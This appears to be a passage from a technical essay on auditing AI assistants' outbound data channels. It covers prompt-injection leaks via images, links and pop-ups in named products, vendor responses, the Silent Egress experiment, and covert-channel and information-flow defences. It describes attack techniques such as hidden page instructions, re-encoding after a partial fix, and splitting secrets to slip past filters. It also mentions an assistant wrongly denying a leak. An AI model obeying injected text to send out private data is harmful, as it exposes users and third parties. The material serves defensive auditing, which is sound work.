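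People who aren't prominent probably need protection too, because an attacker can send the same planted email to thousands of addresses at almost no cost and see which assistants respond. A user who leaves Lockdown Mode off may also expose people who had no say in that choice, such as patients, clients and relatives whose emails are in the user's mailbox.

A better default would depend on the data in the conversation rather than the person's job. ChatGPT could apply the restrictions automatically once a chat reads a connected mailbox or private files, and let the user lift them. OpenAI already has a switch for individual chats, so this would mainly change its default setting. Users would have to lift the restrictions for tasks that combine private mail with live web browsing, but those are the tasks in which the attacks on Deep Research worked.

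### How vendors answer reports

When a researcher reports a leak outside a mode like this, the vendor's answer usually takes one of five forms.

| Response | Example | State of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | OpenAI, pop-ups in ChatGPT's page preview | Closed, if the repair covers the route |
| Fixed in one client only | OpenAI's image check, at first missing from the iPhone and Mac apps | Open in the other clients |
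| Known issue | Google, data theft through Antigravity's browser agent | Open until the vendor announces a fix |
| Intended behaviour | Google, images in Antigravity's chat | Open, with no fix promised |
| Informational | xAI, images in Grok's iPhone app | Open, and the vendor sees no vulnerability |

Google gave two of these answers about Antigravity within days of releasing it in November 2025. A researcher known as P1njc70r reported that the editor could leak data through Markdown images, and said Google had classed this as "intended behavior". Willison notes that Rehberger then pointed to Google's page for security researchers, which listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues. Reports of these issues did not qualify for a reward, but Google said it was working on fixes.

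Customers should expect a channel to stay open if the vendor calls it "intended behaviour", because that means the product works as designed. A vendor that calls it a "known issue" at least concedes that something needs repair. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that Google promised public updates as fixes arrived, which would let customers follow progress.

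A public list of known issues warns users before a fix is ready and saves researchers from documenting the same flaw again. But it also removes the financial reason to look for variants, which the vendor needs to know about to close the whole route. A discussion copied on Brian Lovin's website shows that the web address of Google's page included "invalid-reports". That wording concerns what Google will pay for, and an auditor shouldn't take it to mean that the leaks don't work.

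According to CyberScoop, the security firm Pillar Security reported a later Antigravity flaw on 6 January 2026, which let injected instructions run code even in the editor's Secure Mode. Google patched it 53 days later and paid a bounty. Google may have treated this report differently because the flaw broke a protection that careful users had turned on. The leak that Odson and Morris published in June 2026 still used images in Antigravity's chat, so that route was open seven months after P1njc70r's report.

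xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, was even less receptive. In December 2024 Rehberger, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, described how Grok leaked conversations through images in the iPhone app of the social network X. The web version did not have the flaw. xAI first said it could not reproduce the leak. When Rehberger's original demonstration stopped working a few weeks later, he found another that worked at the first attempt for three volunteers. xAI replied that it had no practical impact and closed all his reports as "Informational".

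Rehberger accepted that people could debate the severity, but he thought that leaking chat messages and a user's network address was clearly a vulnerability. While his reports were open, xAI began giving Grok each user's name, account name and region, so even a new conversation contained data that could be stolen.

Adversa AI, a security firm, showed that when a user asked Grok to summarise a prepared web page, Grok could send the user's chat data to an outsider by opening web addresses, without the user clicking anything. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* lists the data as the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from that conversation. Adversa told xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, 77 days later. Gridinsoft found no public statement from xAI about a fix. The evidence comes from a controlled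 demonstration, and there is no sign that anyone used the method against real users.

Vendors sometimes pay for a vulnerability report without publicly disclosing the flaw. The Next Web reports that researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub's automation service, and that all three companies paid rewards but published no advisories. A buyer who searches only for advisories would miss these findings.

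### When vendors treat the injection as the flaw

Some vendors cite usability, as Google did when it refused to act on links that people click. Others see the injected instructions as the real problem and the leak as one of its effects. Cursor took this view in its reply to Zenity Labs, where it told users to connect only tools with trusted content. The view has some logic, because an assistant that never obeyed a stranger's text would not leak data for one.

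Nobody knows how to build an assistant that reliably resists prompt injection. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) concludes from the Grok case and many earlier ones that language models cannot solve its root causes. If that is right, vendors have reason to spend more effort on closing channels. OpenAI, which calls prompt injection a challenging research problem, decided to do so when it built Lockdown Mode.

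Willison puts the difference in terms of reliability: in security, "99% is a failing grade". Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 attempts this is about 63%, and for 300 about 95%. A fixed rule that blocks every request to an outside server gives the same result on the three-hundredth attempt as on the first. The rule may have a gap, as Check Point's pop-up showed, but a vendor can find it and close it in ordinary code. Adversa AI also says the fix for Grok belongs in the harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls.

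### Good controls that some products lack

A vendor can know how to close a channel and still leave it open in some products. The clearest example is OpenAI's check on web addresses, which was missing from two apps. OpenAI's log viewer and Codex later displayed images that leaked data. Embrace The Red lists incomplete adoption as the final real-world risk, because a safeguard protects only the products whose developers use it. Rehberger had often seen this problem in his security work.

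The same pattern appeared across Grok's apps. In January 2025, weeks after Rehberger's report, xAI released a separate Grok iPhone app with the same leak as the older app. Rehberger said both apps leaked because nothing restricted which servers they could contact, and he described the fix as simple.

A vendor can also inherit an open channel with another company's code. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Antigravity grew out of Windsurf, a code editor whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. Six months later he found that Antigravity still leaked data through chat images and a tool that reads web pages. He guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team. Antigravity also ran tools connected through MCP without asking the developer, so any tool that could send data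 to an outsider added another channel.

The most reliable remedy is a control that every product has to pass through. For images, a vendor's server could remove outside addresses from a reply before sending it to any app. This would protect even an iPhone app whose developers had never heard of the problem, but a viewer for logs that store the original reply would still need its own safeguard. If a product includes another company's code, somebody should check that code's old vulnerability reports before release.

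### Telling a closed case from a closed route

A vendor may mark a leak as fixed after blocking only the demonstration it received. OpenAI's first repair for ShadowLeak stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a URL, but Radware revived the attack with "modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. ChatGPT could still send requests to the attacker's server, so Radware only had to change how it encoded the data.

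xAI's change to Grok shortly after Rehberger published was similar. It kept the chat history and the username out of the first image address that an injected Grok produced. Grok still loaded images from outside servers, however, and Rehberger warned that data might leak later in the conversation. The change made his demonstration fail and left the route open.

The repair to ChatGPT's page preview went further. Duggan reports that OpenAI removed the permissions that let the preview open pop-ups and let those pop-ups escape the sandbox. The browser now blocks pop-ups however the page tries to open them. Check Point retested its technique and found that it no longer worked. The retest and the description of the change together are good evidence that OpenAI closed the pop-up route, though the retest alone would have shown only that one technique had failed. Neither is evidence about other ways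 out of the preview. A week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs had described a separate flaw in the same component that let an attacker take over accounts through a shared chat.

Customers can often check a fix without staging an attack by openly asking the assistant to show an image from their own server, then reading that server's log. The assistant should add a new word to the image's address so that it isn't one the user typed. If no request arrives, the raw text of the reply usually shows whether the display software blocked the image or the model didn't write it. The test needs to be repeated in every app the company uses, because testing the web version would not have shown how Grok behaved on an iPhone.

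## How to list an assistant's outbound channels

An auditor has to know which routes to test before using a server log to check whether one is open. Operating system designers faced the same problem after Lampson described covert channels in 1973. They developed a method for finding such channels and limits for deciding which to tolerate, and the method suits AI assistants better than the limits do.

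### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Richard Kemmerer replaced ad hoc searching with a table that other people could check. Each row is an attribute of a resource that programs share, such as a file's size or whether the file is locked. Each column is an operation a program can perform. The analyst reads the system's description and marks a cell R if the operation reads the attribute, M if it modifies the attribute, or both.

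Here is a simplified matrix for a package server like the one that ChatGPT's sandboxes shared:

| Attribute | Install a package | Attach a note | Read notes | Log in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a package | R | | | |
| Notes on a package | | M | R | |
| Whether the server has a copy of a package | R, M | | | |
| Whether logins are locked | | | | R, M |

An attribute can carry a signal only if its row contains both an R and an M, so the analyst can ignore the contents of packages. The notes are the "shared clipboard" that Check Point found, and the locked logins are the signal from the AppSec Day Israel talk. The server's stored copies could form a timing channel. If one sandbox installs an unusual package and the server keeps a copy, code in another sandbox may detect that the same package now installs faster.

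A row with both letters is still only a candidate. The sender must be able to force the change, the receiver must be able to detect it, and the two need some way to start and to keep their signals in order. Kemmerer says that working out such a scenario takes "imagination and insight". He counts a candidate that meets these conditions as a potential channel unless the two programs are already allowed to communicate, the receiver learns nothing useful, or the sender and receiver are the same program.

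Information can also pass through an intermediate attribute, when one operation reads a secret and changes something else that another operation then reads. Kemmerer therefore adds an R wherever an operation can learn about an attribute indirectly, and repeats this until no new entries appear. The Kiro leak happened this way, through a configuration file. An auditor who recorded only each tool's immediate effect would have missed it.

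Kemmerer claims that the matrix increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel, but not that it guarantees this. The result also depends on the description the analyst works from. A later US government guide, one of *The Rainbow Books*, compares a matrix based on the manuals of a Unix system with an automated analysis of the system's source code. The analysts who used the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one of three attributes and a third for another. Customers of an AI assistant rarely see its source code, so they have to fill gaps in the documentation by testing.

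### Bandwidth thresholds and short secrets

After finding a channel, Kemmerer estimates its bandwidth in bits per second, then decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. The US Defense Department offered limits for that decision in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its 1985 criteria for secure computer systems. The last column of this table applies them to the random 20-character key (about 103 bits) from the section on web pages.

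| Limit | Guidance | Time to send the key at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" and does not belong in a secure system | 1 second |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 0.1 bits per second | Administrators should, where possible, be able to audit the use of anything faster | 17 minutes |

Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and the department did not want to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as a terminal could print. It tolerated channels below 1 bit per second because removing them could cost a lot or slow the system down. These limits did not depend on the length of the secret.

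The guide in *The Rainbow Books* finds the justification for fixed bandwidth limits unsatisfactory and gives two examples. A system that processes 10,000 satellite images could tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, because an hour's leak would expose less than 0.2% of the collection. A system that issues 64-bit encryption keys valid for eight hours couldn't tolerate even 0.1 bits per second, because a key would leak in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that a key would expire before it fully leaked.

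This solution works only for secrets that expire. A diagnosis or a home address stays sensitive for years, and any steady channel will eventually leak it.

Many of an assistant's channels also send data unevenly. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends 100 bits at once and only noise afterwards. Its capacity, a long-run average rate, is zero, yet it could leak almost the whole key. Similarly, an assistant that can load one image a day, with 1,000 characters of encoded data in the image's address, leaks at an average rate of about 0.07 bits per second. That is below every limit in the table, but one such address could hold the key more than fifty times over.

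Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The system's owner decides what length of message may leak, how quickly and how accurately. An assistant's owner might let an outsider learn at most ten bits per session across all channels combined. Ten bits reveal little about a random key, but they could narrow a four-digit PIN to about ten possibilities, so the owner has to base the limit on the most valuable short secret the assistant can read.

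Most entries in an inventory don't require counting bits, because a web address, a comment or a file can hold any short secret. Counting bits matters for the weak signals that remain after a repair, such as which permitted address the assistant chooses. The section on web pages gives the capacity of that signal.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) found in an experiment that an assistant's visible answer is a poor place for an auditor to look for leaks.

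The researchers built an assistant that automatically fetches any web address in the conversation and gives the model the page's title, description and text. People normally don't see the description, so an attacker can hide instructions there. The assistant ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, and had a tool for making web requests. The researchers put a secret directly in the text the model read. The user always asked for a summary of the page.

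The researchers varied three things:

- the place of the hidden instructions: title, description, body or link text
- the address: straight to the page or through redirects
- the leak: the whole secret at once or four pieces in separate requests

This gave 16 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 30 times, for 480 runs. In 423 of them, or 88%, a request reached the attacker's server. (The paper's summary gives 0.89, which is the rate for redirects alone.) In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed them.

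| | Secret sent whole | Secret split into four |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a request reached the attacker | 238 of 240 (99%) | 185 of 240 (77%) |
| Runs with secret data in the first request | 97% | 26% |

Lan and colleagues present the drop from 97% to 26% as evidence that splitting hides a leak from filters that inspect one request at a time. A four-character fragment is hard to recognise, but splitting also made the model's task harder, so some of the drop may come from requests that contained nothing useful.

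The published figures can't settle this. In the split runs, secret data reportedly appeared in the first three requests 16% of the time, less often than in the first request alone. That is impossible under the paper's own definition. The results also don't include how often all four pieces arrived. The 88% is therefore safer to read as how often the model contacted the attacker than as how often the attacker obtained the secret.

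The assistant never contacted the attacker's server in 120 further runs with harmless pages. The researchers conclude that network traffic gives a very clear signal of a leak. The signal was clear in this test, but the harmless pages gave the assistant no reason to contact that server. A company monitoring a real assistant has to pick out a few unwanted requests from thousands of ordinary ones.

### Defences in the experiment

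The researchers then repeated one combination, with the whole secret and instructions in the page's body, using different defences. This kind of comparison is called an ablation.

| Defence | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| Warning in the developer's standing instructions | 20 of 30 |
| Tags that mark the page's text as untrusted | 30 of 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 of 30 |
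| Allow-list of domains | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 of 30 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 of 30 |
| All of these together | 0 of 30 |

The warning helped, but the model still contacted the attacker in most runs. Tags made no difference by themselves, and the gap between 20 and 17 is too small to show that they made the warning more effective.

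The zeros need more caution. The allow-list stopped every request because the researchers deliberately chose a server that wasn't on it. This confirms the block worked, but the attacks on Microsoft and Superhuman went through approved servers. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any address with the word "collect" in its path, which the example attack included but a real attacker would avoid.

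The results for the two content filters are hard to explain. Every run leaked without a defence, and none of the 30 runs with the word filter did, even though the filter blocked something in only 7 of them. With the filter for random-looking text, the model made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such text when the filter is on. But a filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't change what the model writes, so something else in the set-up may have changed.

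An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in a test rig can't show how often a commercial assistant would obey a malicious page. Commercial assistants might obey less often, because the test put the secret in plain view and used minimal developer instructions, and because vendors train their models to resist prompt injection. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might do worse, because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions more closely. They didn't test any commercial products, so their experiment doesn't support either prediction.

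The finding about visible answers probably carries over, because it depends more on how assistants work than on the model's size. A tool call and the final answer are separate outputs, so a harmless answer is no evidence that the call was harmless. ShadowLeak demonstrated this in a commercial product, ChatGPT's Deep Research, which made its request without showing the user.

### Testing with marked dummy data

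Auditors should therefore watch network traffic, and they can recognise private data in it more easily if they planted the data themselves. A test could go as follows:

1. Create a test account with invented data, and put a different random marker in each source the assistant can read, such as one email, one file and one stored memory. A marker that turns up outside then identifies its source.
2. Set aside a domain that nobody uses for anything else, and log both web requests and DNS lookups for it. Visit it once from an ordinary browser to confirm that the logs work.
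3. Openly ask the assistant to produce each kind of output it can make, with a marker in a harmless address on that domain.
4. Open every output in each client, host app and log viewer, then check the logs immediately and again a week later.
5. Sign in as an outsider, such as a guest or a customer, and search for the markers in everything that account can see.

An open request works better here than a simulated attack because the auditor wants to know whether data can get out if the model complies. If the model recognises an attack and refuses, the auditor won't find out. A separate test can measure how often the model follows hidden instructions, but even if it follows none in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence).

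The assistant may encode the marker, so searching the logs for the exact text can miss it. *The Rainbow Books* points out that an audit record generally can't reveal what leaked, since the sender can encrypt it. But if a domain has no other visitors, any request to it shows that the route is open.

Customers of a cloud service can't watch all the traffic the way Lan and colleagues could in their own test setup, so they depend on these logs at the receiving end. They can't rely on the assistant's own account instead, as ChatGPT's mistaken denial showed.

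### A worked inventory

Clerk is a hypothetical assistant that a law firm is considering. It reads employees' mail and files and answers questions in a browser, a phone app and the firm's chat app. It can also save reports to the firm's folders and run code in a sandbox. Clerk has no web search and no tool for sending anything, and its vendor promises in the brochure that it "cannot transmit data outside your firm".

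The auditor starts with what Clerk can output rather than with its list of tools. For each output, the auditor asks which programs will display, store or process it, what those programs request automatically, and who can see the result. The auditor can then use McHugh's list of return channels to find any that were missed. For each possible leak, the auditor adds the control meant to stop it and the evidence that the control works.

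| Carrier | Trigger | Requester | Observer | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image address in a reply, browser | The reply appears | Employee's browser | Owner of the named server | CSP allows no outside images | Test image: no request |
| Image address in a reply, phone app | The reply appears | Employee's phone | Owner of the named server | None | Test image: request arrived |
| Link in a reply or report | A click | Reader's device | Owner of the named server | Warning, in replies only | Test link: request arrived after the click |
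| Link in a chat message | The message arrives | Chat company's server | Owner of the named server | Clerk turns off both kinds of preview | Test link: no request |
| Remote image in a saved report | Someone opens the report, or the file service scans it | Word processor or file server | Owner of the named server | Clerk embeds all pictures | No request on opening or a week later |
| Text of a saved report | Clerk saves the report | None needed | Guests with access to the folder | None | Guest account could read the marker |
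| Choice of which email to open | Clerk opens the email | Mail server | Sender, through a read receipt | Receipts off for Clerk | Test email: no receipt |
| Domain name in Clerk's code | The code runs | Vendor's DNS resolver | Owner of the domain | Vendor has turned lookups off | Test name never reached the DNS log |
| Changes to services that sandboxes share | The code runs | Clerk's sandbox | Other customers | Unknown | Vendor has not answered |
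| Image address in a stored reply | An administrator opens the log | Administrator's browser | Owner of the named server | Viewer shows raw text | Test entry: no request |

The brochure is wrong, although Clerk has no send tool. The phone app is the most urgent problem because it leaks automatically and can carry any text. The firm should block the app until the vendor fixes it. Clerk's reports also reach outsiders whenever an employee saves one in a folder shared with a client, so the firm should limit Clerk to folders without guests.

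The read receipt is easy to overlook because Clerk only reads the email. An attacker who sent several messages could learn something from which ones Clerk opened, just as they could from which of several web addresses it visited. The channel is narrow and the firm has closed it, but it belongs in the table so that nobody turns receipts back on without knowing why they were off.

The firm can't test the shared services itself. It should treat that row as open until the vendor answers, because an unknown control offers no protection. A written answer from the vendor would be weaker evidence than the firm's own test, but the firm could hold the vendor to it.

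Several rows in the table list the same observer, but keeping them separate is worth the extra length. The browser and the phone app handle the same image differently, so a single row for "images in replies" would have hidden the worst leak.

### What a safety document should state

The 1985 criteria, as *The Rainbow Books* describes them, already required makers of highly secure systems to document the results of their channel analysis and the trade-offs in restricting each channel. Makers also had to state the bandwidth of known storage channels whose use an audit could not detect. The guide also expects a method that independent evaluators can repeat.

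A document about an AI assistant should give the following for each version:

- every channel that remains open, including those that need a click
- the clients, host apps and viewers that the developer tested, and those it did not
- the control on each closed channel and the program that enforces it
- every approved destination, with who can read data that arrives there
- anything the sandbox shares with other customers
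- the date and method of each test

For Clerk, the vendor could replace its promise with a statement like this:

Clerk has no tool for sending messages, but its phone app loads outside images automatically, so an image in a reply can pass data to another server without a click. A link can do the same when someone clicks it. The reports Clerk saves to a folder are also an outbound channel, because anyone who can open the folder can read them.

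This is less appealing as marketing, but a buyer can act on it. An attacker could read it too, so the vendor has a reason to leave out the steps of any attack it hasn't yet fixed. That doesn't justify hiding that the channel is open, because attackers can test their own copy of the app, and customers who don't know about the leak will keep using the app.

The inventory describes one version in one setting, and Kemmerer recommended updating the matrix whenever the system changed. An auditor should reopen it when:

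- the vendor adds a tool, a client or a way of displaying replies
- the customer connects another app or another source of data
- an approved domain changes owner or gains a service that outsiders can use
- new people gain access to a place where the assistant writes
- someone reports a leak in a similar product

A new model is a reason to repeat any test that relied on the old model's behaviour. Controls in ordinary code should work the same with the new model, but a model that writes better programs may find outputs that nobody tested. Vendors sometimes change cloud products without telling customers, so the firm should also run the dummy-data test on a schedule.

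### Incomplete lists and information flow control

Nobody can prove that such an inventory is complete, and an attacker needs only one route that the auditor missed. Lampson already doubted that anyone could prove it, and Moskowitz and Kang argue that designers can never remove every covert channel from many practical systems. The reason, as an engineer recalls on Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, is that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

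One response is to block everything by default and permit only particular flows. Information flow control does this by tracking where data came from. The system labels each piece of data. A client's file might be labeled "private" and a stranger's email "untrusted". Anything the assistant derives from both gets both labels. A rule can then stop a tool call if its contents are private and an outsider might see them, or if untrusted text influenced the decision to make the call.

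This approach doesn't have to recognise a secret by its appearance. Lan and colleagues point out that a four-character fragment looks innocent but would keep its source's label. The rule would also catch encoded text if the label survives the encoding.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several designs. CaMeL separates the agent's control flow (which steps it takes and in what order) from the data it handles, and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. Microsoft's FIDES labels data for confidentiality and integrity (trustworthiness) and enforces those labels while the agent runs. Among the 2026 designs, NeuroTaint follows labels through both the model and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the inputs to sensitive tools. Other 2026 papers include *Ghost in the Agent*, *Confuse the Model, Control the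 Flow* and, in October, *PACE*, which ties an agent's permissions to where its data came from.

The main drawback is that labels spread. If one untrusted email marks everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, the assistant can soon do very little. Researchers call this over-tainting. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), some designs reduce it by replacing data with variables that the system can track, but existing methods slow agents down substantially. The field also lacks good rules for when a system may safely relax a label. Many designs ask a person to approve any action that breaks the policy, which brings back the problem of users tiring of approval requests.

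Information flow control also needs a list of outbound channels, because a label has no effect until a program checks it. Lan and colleagues suggest checking at "sinks", places that labelled data must not reach without approval, such as the inputs to network tools and file paths. A designer who put checks only on Clerk's tools would miss the phone app. If Clerk replies to an employee with an image address that contains the employee's private data, the app sends that address to an outside server. Clerk calls no tool to write the reply, and showing employees their own private data is normally allowed.

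Blocking by default has the same limitation. A block only affects data leaving from the place where it runs, and Clerk's data can leave from a browser, a phone, a chat company's server, a file service, a sandbox or an administrator's log viewer.

The two approaches make an incomplete list less dangerous. If the vendor adds a tool and forgets to classify it, a default block stops the tool until somebody does. The block doesn't catch a forgotten display program, because that program receives the reply after the checks have finished. Clerk's designer would have to treat every reply as an exit and restrict the phone app to plain text when a reply draws on private data. The labels can identify such replies, but only the inventory shows that the phone app loads images.
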